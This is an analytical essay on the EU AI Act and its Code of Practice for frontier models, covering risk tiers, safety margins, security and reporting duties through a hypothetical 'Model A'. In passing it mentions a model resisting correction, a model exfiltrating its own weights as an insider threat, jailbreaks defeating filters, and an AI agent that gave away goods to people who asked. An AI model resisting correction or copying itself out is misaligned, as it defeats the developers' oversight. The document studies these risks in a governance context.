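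In one experiment, Anthropic's Claude ran a small office vending machine. It sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version with better models and oversight tools did much better at Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. This was not a loss of control in the Code's sense, and the sums were trivial, but the experiment is a good warning about external validity because the agent's success in one office was a poor guide to its behaviour in another.

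The Code addresses part of this criticism. Its list of capabilities includes autonomy, long-term planning and the use of tools, and it recognises interactions between AI models as a source of risk. Signatories must update their Model Report if access to new tools materially changes what the model can do. A signatory that builds its model into its own agents must monitor the model in those agents after release. Gardhouse and colleagues acknowledge that the Code requires extensive measures against misuse, although the Act contains relatively little about it.

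Under the Code, the AI Office receives reports at intervals, and Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that this is enough oversight for systems that act continuously. Their argument is stronger when another company builds the agent. Suppose a logistics firm connects Model A to its payment system and lets it place orders for weeks at a time. Model A's developer has to test the model in the ways it expects customers to use it, but may never learn about this use. If the firm runs its own copy of the model, the developer may also be unable to stop the agent.

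The criticism therefore applies more to the Act than to the Code. The Code can require a provider to look for dangerous autonomy in its model, but it cannot give the provider control over every agent that others build with that model. Sharing information along the value chain would help, though the Code mostly encourages this and seldom requires it.

### Models in training or used only inside the company

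A company's most capable model is often not yet public. In a May 2026 report cited by Pistillo, METR found that companies' internal models were on average about two months ahead of their public ones. If Model A's training run starts on 2 October 2026 and takes 28 days, staff could use the model for eleven weeks before its release on 15 January 2027. In that time it might write the company's code or help train the next model, with access that no customer would have.

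*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that rules tied to market entry leave gaps in assessing loss of control. Internal models may change faster than public ones because they have no fixed release cycle. Regulators also cannot reliably find out which internal models exist or what they can do.

It is unclear how far the AI Act's duties reach such models. Article 55(1)(b) covers systemic risks that may stem from the development, placing on the market or use of a model. But Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity before a model is placed on the market or put into service. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) contains a similar exclusion.

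On a narrow reading, the duties start at release. The word "development" in Article 55 then describes where a risk comes from, not when the duty begins. If training in October gives Model A a tendency to resist correction, its developer must have dealt with that tendency by the release in January, but does not break the law by using the model internally in November. Recital 97 supports this reading by stating that the duties should apply "once" a model is on the market. Recital 114 calls for evaluations before then, but a recital cannot override an article.

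On a broad reading, the duties already apply during development. The duty to notify the Commission can arise before training starts, and the Commission counts the main training run as part of the model's lifecycle. Early notification would achieve less if providers had no duties for the Commission to supervise until release. A provider also has to do the work before release for the model to be properly evaluated by release day.

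A developer that intends to release a model would prepare in much the same way under either reading. The readings differ in what the Commission can do before the release. On the narrow reading, it could penalise Model A's developer for releasing the model without an adequate assessment, but could not use Article 55 to stop risky internal use in November. The narrow reading fits the wording of Article 2(8) better, but the broad one fits the Act's purpose better.

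It is harder to say whether the Act covers a model that the company never releases. Under Article 2(1)(a), the Act applies to providers that put AI systems into service, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market. This suggests that internal use alone does not bring a model under the Act. Pistillo argues that it can, because putting a system into service includes supplying it for the provider's "own use in the Union". According to recital 97, a provider that builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service should count as having placed the model on the market. On this reading, an internal coding agent used by staff in Paris could bring the underlying model under the Act.

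He adds that the opposite result would be odd, because the Act would then cover a company's internal systems built on weaker, specialised models but not those built on its most capable general-purpose ones.

The main obstacle to Pistillo's argument is another sentence in recital 97, which he quotes only in a footnote. Under that sentence, the duties for models should "in any case not apply" to purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights. His argument therefore seems to fail for much internal use. He also cites the Commission's guidelines, but they count internal use only under similar conditions.

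The exemption still leaves some internal models within the Act's reach. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* mentions companies that might use advanced models to moderate content or analyse users' private data, which could affect people's rights. A model that writes most of the code for a commercial product may be essential to that product. A model that only helps researchers find better ways to train future models is less clearly essential to a product, though this use raises the most concern about loss of control.

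The company might also rely on Article 2(6), which exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo reads the exemption narrowly because recital 25 treats product-oriented research separately. He compares it with the EU's chemicals law, REACH, which limits scientific research to controlled conditions and less than one tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, a model organism in a laboratory would be exempt, but a model that improves the company's training methods would not.

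He acknowledges that the chemicals analogy has limits. Some scientific projects are enormous, and the EU's data protection law describes scientific research broadly enough to include privately funded work. But his conclusion doesn't depend on the analogy, because the word "sole" already excludes any model that the company also developed for commercial purposes.

Whether the Act applies to an internal model can also depend on location. For example, a company could keep the model on servers in California and let only its American staff use it. Pistillo suggests that the Act might still apply if staff in the EU used the results. However, he relies on Article 2(1)(c), which concerns AI systems, and it is doubtful that this provision would also trigger the duties for general-purpose models.

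The Code covers internal use more clearly than the Act does. Signatories may proceed with a model's development, release or use only if they have determined that the risks are acceptable, and the European Commission's glossary defines "use" to include the signatory's own use. If Model A's developer has signed the chapter, it therefore cannot wait until January to consider what the model might do inside the company. The developer must also describe in its Model Report how it has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

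The Code requires signatories to complete a full assessment and a Model Report before they place a model on the market, but it sets no equivalent deadline for a model that is only used internally. Such a model might undergo only the lighter tests that signatories run during development. The AI Office might first learn of it from the Model Report on a different model, which must outline how the signatory plans to use other AI models in further development over the next six months. If the Act does not cover the internal model, the signatory's commitment to keep its risks acceptable is voluntary.

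## Deciding whether the risk is acceptable, and reducing it

Once a provider has estimated the risks, it has to decide whether to go ahead. Under Commitment 4 of the Code, each signatory sets and justifies its own limits on how much risk may remain, and proceeds only if the model stays within them. Neither Article 55 of the AI Act nor the Code specifies what those limits should be.

### Tiers and the safety margin

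A signatory must define systemic risk tiers for each of the four specified risks. It defines each tier by what the model can do, and may add other measures such as the model's propensities or an estimate of the harm. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. For any other systemic risk on its list, the signatory may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. For example, if Model A's developer kept emotional dependence on its list, it might set a limit on the share of companion-app users who show signs of it.

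To plan for the tier it has not yet reached, a company must outline in its Framework the safeguards that each tier requires, and estimate when it will have a model beyond the highest tier it has reached. Reaching a tier does not in itself make a risk unacceptable. Anthropic, for instance, treats some of its models as having reached its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but still offers them, with stricter safeguards.

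A signatory cannot simply compare a test score with a tier. It must include a safety margin that takes account of:

- changes in the source of the risk, such as improvements to the model after the test
- weaknesses in the assessment, such as under-elicitation or the poor accuracy of similar assessments in the past
- safeguards that attackers may get around or disable

The signatory may develop, release or use the model only if each identified risk and the overall risk are acceptable. If any of these risks is unacceptable, or foreseeably soon will be, the signatory must act before proceeding. It must withhold the model, restrict access to it, withdraw it or recall it, as necessary. It must also add mitigations, then identify and analyse the risks again and decide whether they are acceptable. The Commission's separate power to order a recall comes from the Act and also covers companies that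 have not signed.

### Model A passes, then fails

Suppose Model A's developer bases a cyber offence tier on 200 simulated attacks on company networks. A model reaches the tier if it completes 60% of them. In December 2026 Model A completes 96, or 48%. The developer adds 10 percentage points for under-elicitation. The adjusted score of 58% is below the tier's threshold, so the developer judges the cyber risk acceptable. If the other risks are acceptable too, the release can go ahead on 15 January 2027.

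In March the developer wants to let Model A run its own code and browse the web. With these tools the model completes 110 attacks, or 55%, and the same margin brings the total to 65%. Model A has now reached the tier without the safeguards that the developer's Framework prescribes for it, so the developer may not offer the tools yet. Because this is a deliberate change to the model, the Code requires a full new assessment before the change reaches the market. (If the developer was already considering the tools in December, it should have included them in the first test.)

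The developer could drop the tools, which would take the model back to 58%, or add safeguards and assess the model again. Suppose it limits the tools to vetted customers and installs a filter that blocks requests for attacks. Testers using jailbreaks now get the model to complete 38% of the exercises. The developer widens the margin to 15 points, because criminals may find better jailbreaks than its testers did, and arrives at 53%. It might then judge the risk acceptable. But the filter has not made the underlying model any less capable, so the developer also needs a higher tier, perhaps at 80%, that Model A has not reached.

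All these figures are invented, and they hide the most important choices. One is where to put the tier. In the hospital scenario, the developer estimated a 2% annual chance of a successful attack, partly because it gave Model A a 10% chance of supplying something that worked. If a model that scored 60% had a 15% chance of doing so, the result would be:

0.5 × 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.03

By putting the tier at 60%, the developer would be accepting almost a 3% annual chance of an attack on many hospitals before it required stronger safeguards. No test can show that this limit should be 3% and not 1%. The link between the score and the harm is also largely guesswork. As a note in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) points out, benchmark scores have no clear relationship to the capacity for real-world harm. (METR is an organisation that tests advanced AI models, and the document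 is a sample of what a signatory might write.)

The size of the margin is just as open. With 200 exercises, chance alone produces an error of about 7 points either way, and the developer's 10-point margin covered only under-elicitation. Adding both to the model's score gives 65%, so Model A would have failed in December. Taking the square root of the sum of their squares, a more lenient way to combine independent errors, still gives a margin of about 12 points and a total of just over 60%. A developer that wanted to release the model could choose the 10-point margin and still describe it as "appropriate".

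The Code also requires a decision about overall risk but, as METR observes, does not prescribe a method. One option METR mentions is a single tolerance, such as no more than a 10% chance per year that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Suppose Model A's developer puts each of the four specified risks at 2% a year and treats them as independent. The chance of at least one occurring is then 1 − 0.98^4, or about 7.8%. The developer could therefore meet a 3% limit on each risk and still exceed a 5% limit on overall risk. Independence is also doubtful, since one good jailbreak could defeat the safeguards against several risks at once.

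### Safety mitigations

Commitment 5 requires safety mitigations that suit how the signatory releases its model and are sufficiently robust against people trying to defeat them. A company that runs its model as an online service can filter requests and answers, watch for suspicious patterns, ban users and expand access gradually. Most of these measures don't work once people can download the model. They can run it without the filter and may be able to fine-tune away its refusals, so the developer has to rely more on what it did during training, such as removing dangerous material from the data.

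Filtering the data has limits too. According to METR's sample policy, users could restore some dangerous chemical or biological capabilities by supplying the missing information in a prompt or as fine-tuning data. In such cases the company may check users' identities first. The policy also lists ways safeguards fail. Many requests have both legitimate and harmful uses, attackers can rephrase a request to look innocent, and a company may ban a user only after the damage is done. Attackers can also split a task into harmless-looking pieces and give them to different models. A filter that checks one request at a time will have trouble detecting this, even if it scores well in tests.

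The Code's examples include more ambitious techniques, such as ways for AI agents to identify themselves and "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees" about a model's behaviour. METR suggests that one way to provide such a guarantee is a safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe in a particular setting. It concedes that the methods for building and criticising these arguments are limited, especially for misaligned models. For now, a signatory that relied on a safety case alone would have weak grounds for claiming that the risk is acceptable.

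Safeguards can also be too broad. The chapter's recitals encourage, but do not require, signatories to develop targeted methods, such as ones that reduce biological risks without unduly obstructing medical research. A signatory in doubt has more reason to block too much than too little, because the AI Office will examine the remaining risks but not the research that the safeguards prevented.

### Protecting the model from theft

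A thief who copies a model's parameters can run the model without the company's filters. Judging the risk acceptable therefore depends on keeping the model secure. Commitment 6 spells out the duty of adequate cybersecurity in Article 55(1)(d) of the Act. A signatory begins by setting a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers its defences should stop.

The goal must cover at least insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state. The European Commission's glossary roughly equates the outsiders with ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to EUR 1 million. They already have major infrastructure for cyber-attacks but no access to the company. Over four months, that is at most EUR 25,000 per person per month, a plausible budget for a criminal gang but a small one for a government. States are covered only as "other expected threat actors", so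 the signatory has to judge whether to expect them. A company with one of the world's most capable models would struggle to justify leaving them out.

Insiders include disgruntled employees and industrial spies. The Code also treats a model that copies its own parameters out of the company as an insider threat, which makes security part of the defence against loss of control.

Appendix 4 lists objectives and a method for achieving each of them:

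| Area | Examples of methods |
| --- | --- |
| General security | Multi-factor authentication, email filtering, regular software updates |
| Unreleased parameters | A register of every copy, encryption with at least 256-bit security, restricted access to data centres |
| Software that can reach the parameters | Security reviews, limits on output, a check of access rights at least every six months |
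| Insiders | Background checks, staff training, isolated environments for running models |
| Assurance | Simulated attacks, rewards for finding flaws, a team that responds to alerts |

A simple limit on output can make a model harder to steal. Model A has 100 billion parameters, which take up about 200 gigabytes at two bytes each. If the developer caps an interface's output at one gigabyte a day, an intruder would need about 200 days to copy the model that way, and the security team would have a good chance of noticing.

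A signatory may replace a listed method with another that achieves the same objective, but it must justify the change to the AI Office. It may also introduce the measures in stages as the model becomes more capable. Staging is sensible for a half-trained model, but if capabilities improve faster than expected, the model could be worth stealing before the stronger protection is ready.

The security commitment ends when the signatory securely deletes the parameters or makes them publicly available for download. A thief would gain nothing by stealing parameters that anyone can download for free. But before publishing them, the signatory must find the risks acceptable, taking into account that users can remove the safeguards and that a recall will not retrieve their copies.

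The same reasoning explains why the Code exempts a model that is less capable than at least one model people can already download. The Code does not specify which capabilities count, and an open model might be better than Model A at most tasks but worse at cyber-attacks. It would be safer to apply the exemption only if the open model is at least as capable for every systemic risk, since theft of Model A would otherwise give criminals a capability they could not already download. Article 55(1)(d) contains no such exemption, although the word "adequate" leaves the Commission room to reach a similar result.

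### What a compliant policy might look like

METR wrote its sample policy from the viewpoint of an imaginary developer. It published one version in August 2025 and another in November, which marks the passages that come from the Code. The following table combines tiers from both:

| Risk | Tier | Some of the safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber offence, tier 1 | Solves, half the time, challenges that take a median expert 8 hours | Identity checks for advanced cyber functions, monitoring, filters |
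| Cyber offence, tier 2 | The same for challenges that take 40 hours | Background checks, limits on use, advance warning to government agencies |
| CBRN | Greatly helps non-experts to obtain or use chemical or biological weapons that could kill more than 100 people | Thousands of hours of testing without finding a jailbreak that works universally |
| Loss of control (AI research) | Completes, half the time, research projects that take experts at least 8 hours, or more than doubles researchers' speed | Limits on unsupervised changes to code and data, a safety case that an outside organisation approves |
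| Harmful manipulation | Left blank | A ban on manipulative uses, filters, monitoring of conversations |

The cyber tiers show one way to make a tier measurable. Two laboratories could test whether a model solves eight-hour challenges half the time and get similar answers, whereas they could easily disagree about whether it can carry out "sophisticated attacks". The safety margin could use the same units. If a model managed five-hour challenges and the developer doubled the figure to ten to allow for poor elicitation, the model would count as having reached the first tier.

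The CBRN tier is less direct. METR presumes that a model has reached it if the model does about as well on biology benchmarks as three named models from 2025 whose developers had taken precautions. Evidence such as a laboratory trial could overturn the presumption, but the result of the 2026 trial with 153 novices was too uncertain for a developer to rely on. The tier leaves out radiological weapons, which METR expects to cause relatively few deaths, and nuclear weapons, although a signatory has to assess both risks.

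In the November version, METR requires the imaginary developer to put security in place earlier than the other safeguards, before development of a model begins, because a thief could take a dangerous model before anyone has tested it. The policy uses security levels from RAND, an American research organisation. The first cyber tier requires SL3, which should stop most malicious attackers, and the second requires SL4, which should stop sophisticated attackers working for states. In August, METR had noted that security measures at SL4 and above did not yet exist. If that is still true, a company that adopted this policy could not start developing a model for the second tier.

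A company should not copy the document as it stands. The Code requires a signatory's Framework to be state-of-the-art and to reduce risks to acceptable levels, and METR does not believe the document does either. The eight-hour tiers are also more than a year old, and the leading models have probably passed them. The blank for harmful manipulation is the most telling part, because every signatory needs a measurable tier for that risk and METR, which specialises in testing models, did not propose one.

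### Who is responsible inside the company

The people who profit from a release are poorly placed to judge its risks alone. Commitment 8 therefore requires a signatory to define responsibilities at every level of the organisation. Model A's developer could meet the requirement with an arrangement like this:

- A risk committee of the board oversees how the company manages systemic risk.
- The heads of research and product manage the risks that their own work creates, including the response to serious incidents.
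- A chief risk officer, who runs neither research nor product development, supports and monitors them.
- The head of internal audit checks whether the process works and reports to the board.

The Code presumes that a signatory has fulfilled this part of the commitment if it adopts such a structure in a form appropriate to its risks. Smaller companies can use a simpler one, for example with a single board member responsible for oversight. A signatory's leadership must also make sure the people in these roles have enough staff, money, information and computing power.

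The last part of the commitment concerns the company's culture. Signs of a healthy culture include anonymous surveys in which staff say they feel able to raise concerns, an annual reminder of the whistleblower policy, and no retaliation against people who report systemic risks to the authorities. These are only examples, so a company could choose the ones that are easiest to show.

If the head of product wants to release Model A on 15 January and the chief risk officer considers a 10-point margin too small, the Code does not specify who decides. The company only has to describe in the Model Report how it made the decision. Giving the risk officer a veto would have been a stronger safeguard, although an officer whom the chief executive can dismiss might hesitate to use it.

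### The objection to self-set limits

Palumbo (2025), in *Systemic Risk Management and the Constitutional Limits of Delegating Political Discretion*, argues that EU law does not allow the legislature to leave choices like these to companies. He relies on *Meroni* (1958), in which the EU's highest court examined a public authority's transfer of powers to private bodies. He also relies on Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the legislature delegate only "non-essential" rules to the Commission. From these sources and later cases, he derives the principle that the legislature may delegate technical decisions that a court can review against objective criteria, but must itself make political choices, which weigh conflicting interests.

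In his view, systemic risk management consists largely of political choices. The Act protects "society as a whole" and other interests that have no settled legal meaning, and how companies interpret them largely determines what the Act achieves. Companies may also end up restricting other people's fundamental rights to reduce a risk. He thinks supervision by the Commission does not solve the problem, because the Commission is part of the executive and may not make such choices either.

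Palumbo is right that a company makes a political choice, in the ordinary sense, when it decides that a 3% annual chance of a catastrophe is tolerable. It is less certain that the Act unlawfully delegates public power. Model A's developer decides whether its own product is safe enough to sell, as manufacturers in many industries do, and the Commission and the courts can overrule it. That differs from giving a public authority's powers to a private body. The delegation argument is stronger when a company governs other people's conduct. Palumbo acknowledges that this is clearer under the Digital Services Act, where platforms restrict what users may post, than under the AI Act. He also notes that the court has never ruled on political discretion in risk-based regulation.

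The objection can also be made on practical grounds, without constitutional theory. Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026) reviewed more than 40 regulatory documents from several countries in *Global AI Governance Overview* and concluded that rules on risk assessment contain detailed structural requirements but too little guidance on how to carry them out. Commitment 4 fits this description well because it requires a signatory to have tiers, a margin and a justification, but doesn't specify where a tier should lie, how to calculate a margin or how to add risks together. Two signatories could therefore test equally dangerous models, follow every step and reach opposite decisions about whether the risk is acceptable.

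Under the Code's principle of proportionality, scrutiny must increase with the risk, so a signatory could not justify a brief check of a model that might help someone build a biological weapon. But the principle mainly governs how thoroughly a company examines and documents a risk, and does not specify how much risk is acceptable. Palumbo makes a similar point about the Digital Services Act's requirement that mitigation be proportionate. He considers it too elastic, because the company judges how serious a risk is and can thereby decide what counts as a proportionate response.

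The state-of-the-art requirement is more useful. It gives the AI Office an outside standard for a company's tests, elicitation and methods of estimating risk. It probably also constrains the company's risk limits somewhat, because a Framework with much looser tiers than those of other leading developers would be hard to call state-of-the-art. It would not constrain them if all the developers loosened their tiers together, because research cannot establish how much risk the public should bear.

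Review by the AI Office is the strongest answer. A signatory must justify to the office in detail why the risks are acceptable, and must include its safety margins and the conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. The timing also helps, because Model A's developer has to confirm its Framework by 29 October 2026, four weeks after it notified the Commission and well before the final tests in December. If it raised the tier from 60% to 70% after a disappointing result, it would have to record and explain the change. The office could also compare the tiers of different companies, which no single company can do in full.

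This makes arbitrary limits difficult to hide, but companies can still set lenient ones. The office does not have to approve a limit before release, and the Code contains no figure it could cite if it objected later. Tests for cyber offence are fairly good, so published research, comparison with competitors and official review should together keep most companies' limits within a reasonable range. These checks are much weaker for harmful manipulation and loss of control, because reviewers have no reliable measurements with which to challenge a company's judgement.

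The chairs who drafted the chapter recommended that the AI Office keep supplementing the Code with guidance, and signatories have agreed to interpret the chapter in line with any such guidance. Guidance on where to set the tiers for the four specified risks would largely meet the practical objection, but it would do little to meet the constitutional one. On Palumbo's reasoning, it would only move the choice from the companies to the Commission, which is not the legislature either.

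## What must be written down, and who receives it

Regulators can check a provider's decision only if the provider has recorded how it made that decision. The AI Act requires technical documentation for the authorities and information for downstream companies, which build the model into their own products. The Code adds a Framework, a Model Report and other records.

| Record | Legal basis | Main content | Recipient | Deadline |
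| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical documentation | Act, Article 53(1)(a) and Annex XI, Section 1 | Architecture, training, data, compute, energy use | AI Office, and national authorities through it | On request, by the date in the request |
| Extra part for models with systemic risk | Act, Annex XI, Section 2 | Evaluation methods and results, adversarial testing, how software components fit together | As above | As above |
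| Information for downstream companies | Act, Article 53(1)(b) and Annex XII | Intended tasks, use policy, technical requirements, type and origin of data | Companies that intend to build on the model | Available from release |
| Model Documentation | Code, Transparency chapter | Everything in Annex XI, Section 1 and Annex XII | AI Office on request; downstream companies without asking | Complete at release |
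| Framework | Code, Commitment 1 | How the company manages systemic risk across its models | AI Office | Confirmed within four weeks of notification and at least two weeks before release; sent within five business days |
| Model Report | Code, Commitment 7 | Risk assessment of the model and reasons for proceeding | AI Office | By release, with a possible delay of 15 business days |
| Additional records | Code, Measure 10.1 | Detailed descriptions of the architecture, integration into systems, evaluations and safeguards; key decisions | AI Office on request | Kept up to date |

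The duties under the Act bind every provider of a model with systemic risk. Signatories fulfil them through the Code's Model Documentation and Measure 10.1 records. A company that signed only the Safety and Security chapter, as xAI did, must find its own way to meet Article 53.

A company that has not signed the Code of Practice does not have to send the AI Office documents called a Framework or a Model Report, but it reports on how it intends to comply with the Act. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page directs both signatories and non-signatories to submit their documents through EU SEND, a secure online platform.

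### Documentation for authorities and downstream companies

The technical documentation must cover how the provider trained and tested the model, and the results of its evaluation. The European Commission's *Article 53* text allows the Commission to prescribe methods of measurement and to amend Annexes XI and XII as technology develops, so the required content could grow without a new law.

Signatories can use the Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which marks each item for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream companies. The AI Office gets the most precise figures. For Model A, some of the entries would be:

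| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream companies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters | 1.0 × 10^11 | A range | The same range |
| Training compute | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Nothing |
| Training data | 2.0 × 10^13 tokens | 2 × 10^13 tokens | Nothing |
| Training time | 28 days on 10,000 chips, or 280,000 chip-days | Less than a month | Nothing |
| Types of data source | Yes | Yes | Yes |
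| How the company obtained and selected the data | Yes | Yes | Nothing |

The form gives downstream companies less information than the Act appears to require. Annex XII, as reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Annex XII* page, includes "the architecture and number of parameters", but the form gives these companies only a range for the parameter count. Article 53(1)(b) allows for the protection of trade secrets, which may justify the range, but a provider that has already published the exact number would have no reason to withhold it.

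Downstream companies can ask for more information if they need it to understand the model's capabilities and limitations or to comply with the Act. Suppose a recruitment software firm that uses Model A needs to know how the developer looked for bias in the training data. That item on the form is only for the authorities, so the firm has to ask for it. If the developer receives the request on 1 March 2028, it must answer by 15 March, because the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter* allows 14 days except in exceptional circumstances. The developer can still refuse to reveal a trade secret, and the chapter doesn't specify who settles the disagreement.

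The AI Office must state the legal basis and purpose of each request for Model Documentation, and may request only what is strictly necessary at the time. A national authority investigating the recruitment software can obtain information about Model A this way, but only through the AI Office.

### The Framework

A Framework covers all of a company's models. It must set out the risk tiers, safeguards and division of responsibilities, as well as whether governments or other outsiders can influence a decision to proceed, and by what process.

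The company can use ranges or probabilities to estimate when it will have a model above the highest risk tier its models have already reached. Model A's developer might put a 60% chance on having a model above its first cyber tier by the end of 2027, and would have to explain its assumptions. Such forecasting is difficult enough that the signatories and the AI Office discussed it at their taskforce's third meeting, CADE reported. The Code allows companies to draw on joint forecasts, which should at least make it harder for one company to predict a late date because it suits them.

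A Framework is "confirmed" once it has the approvals that the company's own procedures require. The AI Office then receives an unredacted copy, but doesn't have to approve it. Each update needs a version number, a date and a changelog that explains the changes.

The company must reassess its Framework every 12 months from the model's release, or sooner if it has reason to think that the Framework, or its compliance with it, has been seriously undermined. It must look for cases in which it broke its own rules, explain them and plan how to prevent future breaches. But the European Commission's text requires the company to send only the Framework and its updates, and doesn't expressly mention the assessment. The AI Office may therefore have to request the assessment, although it is the document most likely to contain an admission that the company broke its rules.

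### Inside the Model Report

A Model Report begins with the model's architecture, its training and how it differs from the company's other models. It lists the versions people will use, including any with weaker safeguards. It also states which principles the company intends the model to follow, how the model should rank conflicting instructions and which topics it should refuse to discuss. The company must include the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a user types anything.

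The company also records why it decided to proceed, whether outsiders influenced that decision, and the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold.

In December 2026, Model A completed 48% of its simulated network attacks, and the developer's tier begins at 60%. The developer could specify that it must update the report if a better elicitation method raises the score by 12 points or more, or if someone publishes a jailbreak that defeats the cyber safeguards. These conditions need to be specific. "A significant change in the threat landscape" would be almost useless, because the developer could always argue that a change was not significant.

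The longest part contains the evidence. The company must provide all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, and explain how it ran and scored the tests, how it drew out the model's abilities and, where possible, how humans performed. It must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities, which shows how much the company's conclusion depends on its safeguards.

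For each relevant evaluation, the report must include at least five random samples of what went into the model and what came out. A score of 48% could conceal a broken test. Suppose 20 of the 200 attack exercises failed because the practice network crashed, and the developer counted them as failures by the model. The chance that none of five random samples comes from those 20 is:

(180/200) × (179/199) × (178/198) × (177/197) × (176/196) ≈ 0.59

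With five samples, the AI Office would therefore have only a 41% chance of seeing the problem, compared with more than 99% with 50 samples. Five samples are enough to show what a test looks like, but not to audit it. The Code partly makes up for this by requiring the company to provide a sufficiently large number of samples if the AI Office asks. The company must also include any run that materially affects the understanding of a risk, even if the random selection missed it.

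The report then describes the safety measures and their limits, along with the security measures. It includes or links to available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, who still control how their findings are published. The company must explain why it chose its evaluators, or why it used none. Evaluators can also tell the AI Office directly how much access and time they had, which is useful if they thought either was too little.

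Finally, the company outlines the techniques and assets it plans to use to develop the model over the next six months, how future models may differ, and which new safeguards it intends to introduce. The AI Office treats these plans as subject to change. The company must also report developments that materially change the wider risk landscape, such as a much more efficient architecture or a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to follow.

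Companies can refer to documents they have already sent instead of repeating them. They can also cover several models in one report if the AI Office could not understand the assessment of one model without those of the others.

### The filing dates for Model A

If its developer has signed both chapters, Model A's main dates are as follows:

| Date | What is due |
| --- | --- |
| 1 October 2026 | The developer notifies the Commission, as the Act requires |
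| 29 October 2026 | Last day to confirm the Framework |
| 5 November 2026 | Last day to give the AI Office the Framework, if the developer confirmed it on 29 October |
| 15 January 2027 | Release; Model Report and Model Documentation due |
| 5 February 2027 | Full Model Report due if the AI Office accepts the maximum delay |
| 15 July 2027 | First six-monthly update, counted from a report delivered on 15 January |
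| 15 January 2028 | First regular Framework assessment |

The Framework is due four weeks after the developer notifies the Commission or two weeks before release, whichever is earlier. Here those dates are 29 October and 1 January, so the Framework is due by 29 October. If the developer had notified the Commission on 20 December instead, the 1 January deadline would have applied.

The 5 November and 5 February dates were calculated by counting Monday to Friday as business days, without adjusting for public holidays, because the Code doesn't define a business day. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) has a rule for counting time, but it covers deadlines in the Act and in the regulation itself, not those in the Code. A cautious developer would agree on the exact date with the AI Office in advance.

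A developer can send the full Model Report late only if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith and the developer sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must contain the reasons for proceeding and any material changes to the risk landscape, but it need not contain the evaluation results, the samples or the outside reports. People could therefore be using Model A for three weeks while the AI Office had the developer's conclusions but not the evidence for them. This is a weakness, although the developer must still have completed its risk assessment before release.

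### When the Model Report needs an update

A company must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the report's justification. New tools, a serious incident or a better test could each be enough. The company has a "reasonable amount of time" to finish the update, but if it is deliberately changing the model, it must finish before the change reaches the market. It must give the AI Office any confirmed update within five business days, though the 15-day delay is also available here.

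Companies must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. If Model A's developer adds the coding and browsing tools and sends an updated report on 31 March 2027, the next one would be due by 30 September. The Code doesn't specify when the six months start, but counting from the last report is the most natural reading.

There are three exceptions:

1. The model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report.
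2. The company will release a more capable model in less than a month.
3. The model counts as similarly safe or safer for every identified risk.

Under the second exception, a developer with an update due on 15 July could skip it if a stronger model was coming out on 10 August. If that release was delayed to October, the reason for the exception would no longer apply and the developer should send the update, although the Code doesn't address this case. The first exception doesn't cover changes outside the company. If attackers learn to defeat Model A's safeguards, the developer may have to update its report even though the model hasn't changed.

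### What the public sees, and what stays confidential

Under Measure 10.2 of the Code, companies must publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports, not the full documents, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. A summary of a Model Report must describe the assessment results and the safeguards in general terms. The Code sets no deadline for publication and requires no summary for a model that counts as similarly safe or safer.

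The Code gives no examples of when publication is necessary. It might be necessary when downstream companies must keep a safeguard switched on, and so need to know about it, or when outside researchers could improve a test. The company makes the first judgement, and it has an interest in deciding that publication is unnecessary. The Transparency chapter is weaker still, as it only encourages signatories to consider publishing their Model Documentation. By contrast, Article 53(1)(d) of the Act requires every provider to publish a summary of its training content, whatever the model's risks.

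Article 78 of the Act requires the authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, and to keep the documents secure. Article 53(7) applies these protections to the documentation that authorities obtain under the Act, and the Code extends them to Frameworks and Model Reports. The protections limit what the AI Office may pass on, but they don't allow a signatory to withhold part of its report from the office. A company may redact only what national security laws require it to. A US developer that tested its model with classified nuclear information, for example, might have to black out the results.

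Once the Commission opens proceedings that could lead to a fine, some outsiders may see a developer's confidential information. Suppose the Commission accuses another developer of inadequate testing and cites Model A's report as a comparison. The accused company would receive a version without business secrets, but a few named outside lawyers and technical experts could normally see the full text. They may not share it with their client. In exceptional cases, the Commission can refuse even this access if the likely harm outweighs the accused company's need for the document.

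### Reliefs for smaller companies

Small and medium-sized enterprises (broadly, those with fewer than 250 employees) and "small mid-caps" (broadly, fewer than 750) can include less detail in the Model Report if their size and capacity make this necessary. The measures on the Framework and the Model Report do not fully exempt these companies, so they should expect to file both, although a recital of the Code suggests that they may be exempt from some reporting commitments.

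A small company could plausibly train a model with systemic risk. Model A's main training run takes about 6.7 million chip-hours, or about USD 13 million at an assumed price of USD 2 per hour, which a well-funded start-up could afford. The start-up's model could be as dangerous as one from a much larger company, so it makes sense to limit the relief for small companies to the level of detail in their reports. A shorter report is acceptable as long as the AI Office can still follow the reasoning.

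### Is it too much paperwork, or too little?

The complaint about burden is weakest for the Model Documentation. The recommended lengths in the form add up to only about 3,000 words, and the rest is mostly figures, links and boxes to tick. The Model Report is much longer, but most of the effort goes into the tests, which Article 55 requires in some form anyway. Exporting five samples from each of 40 evaluations should take little time. Updates take more effort because the company has to base them on a full risk assessment, although it can reuse earlier work.

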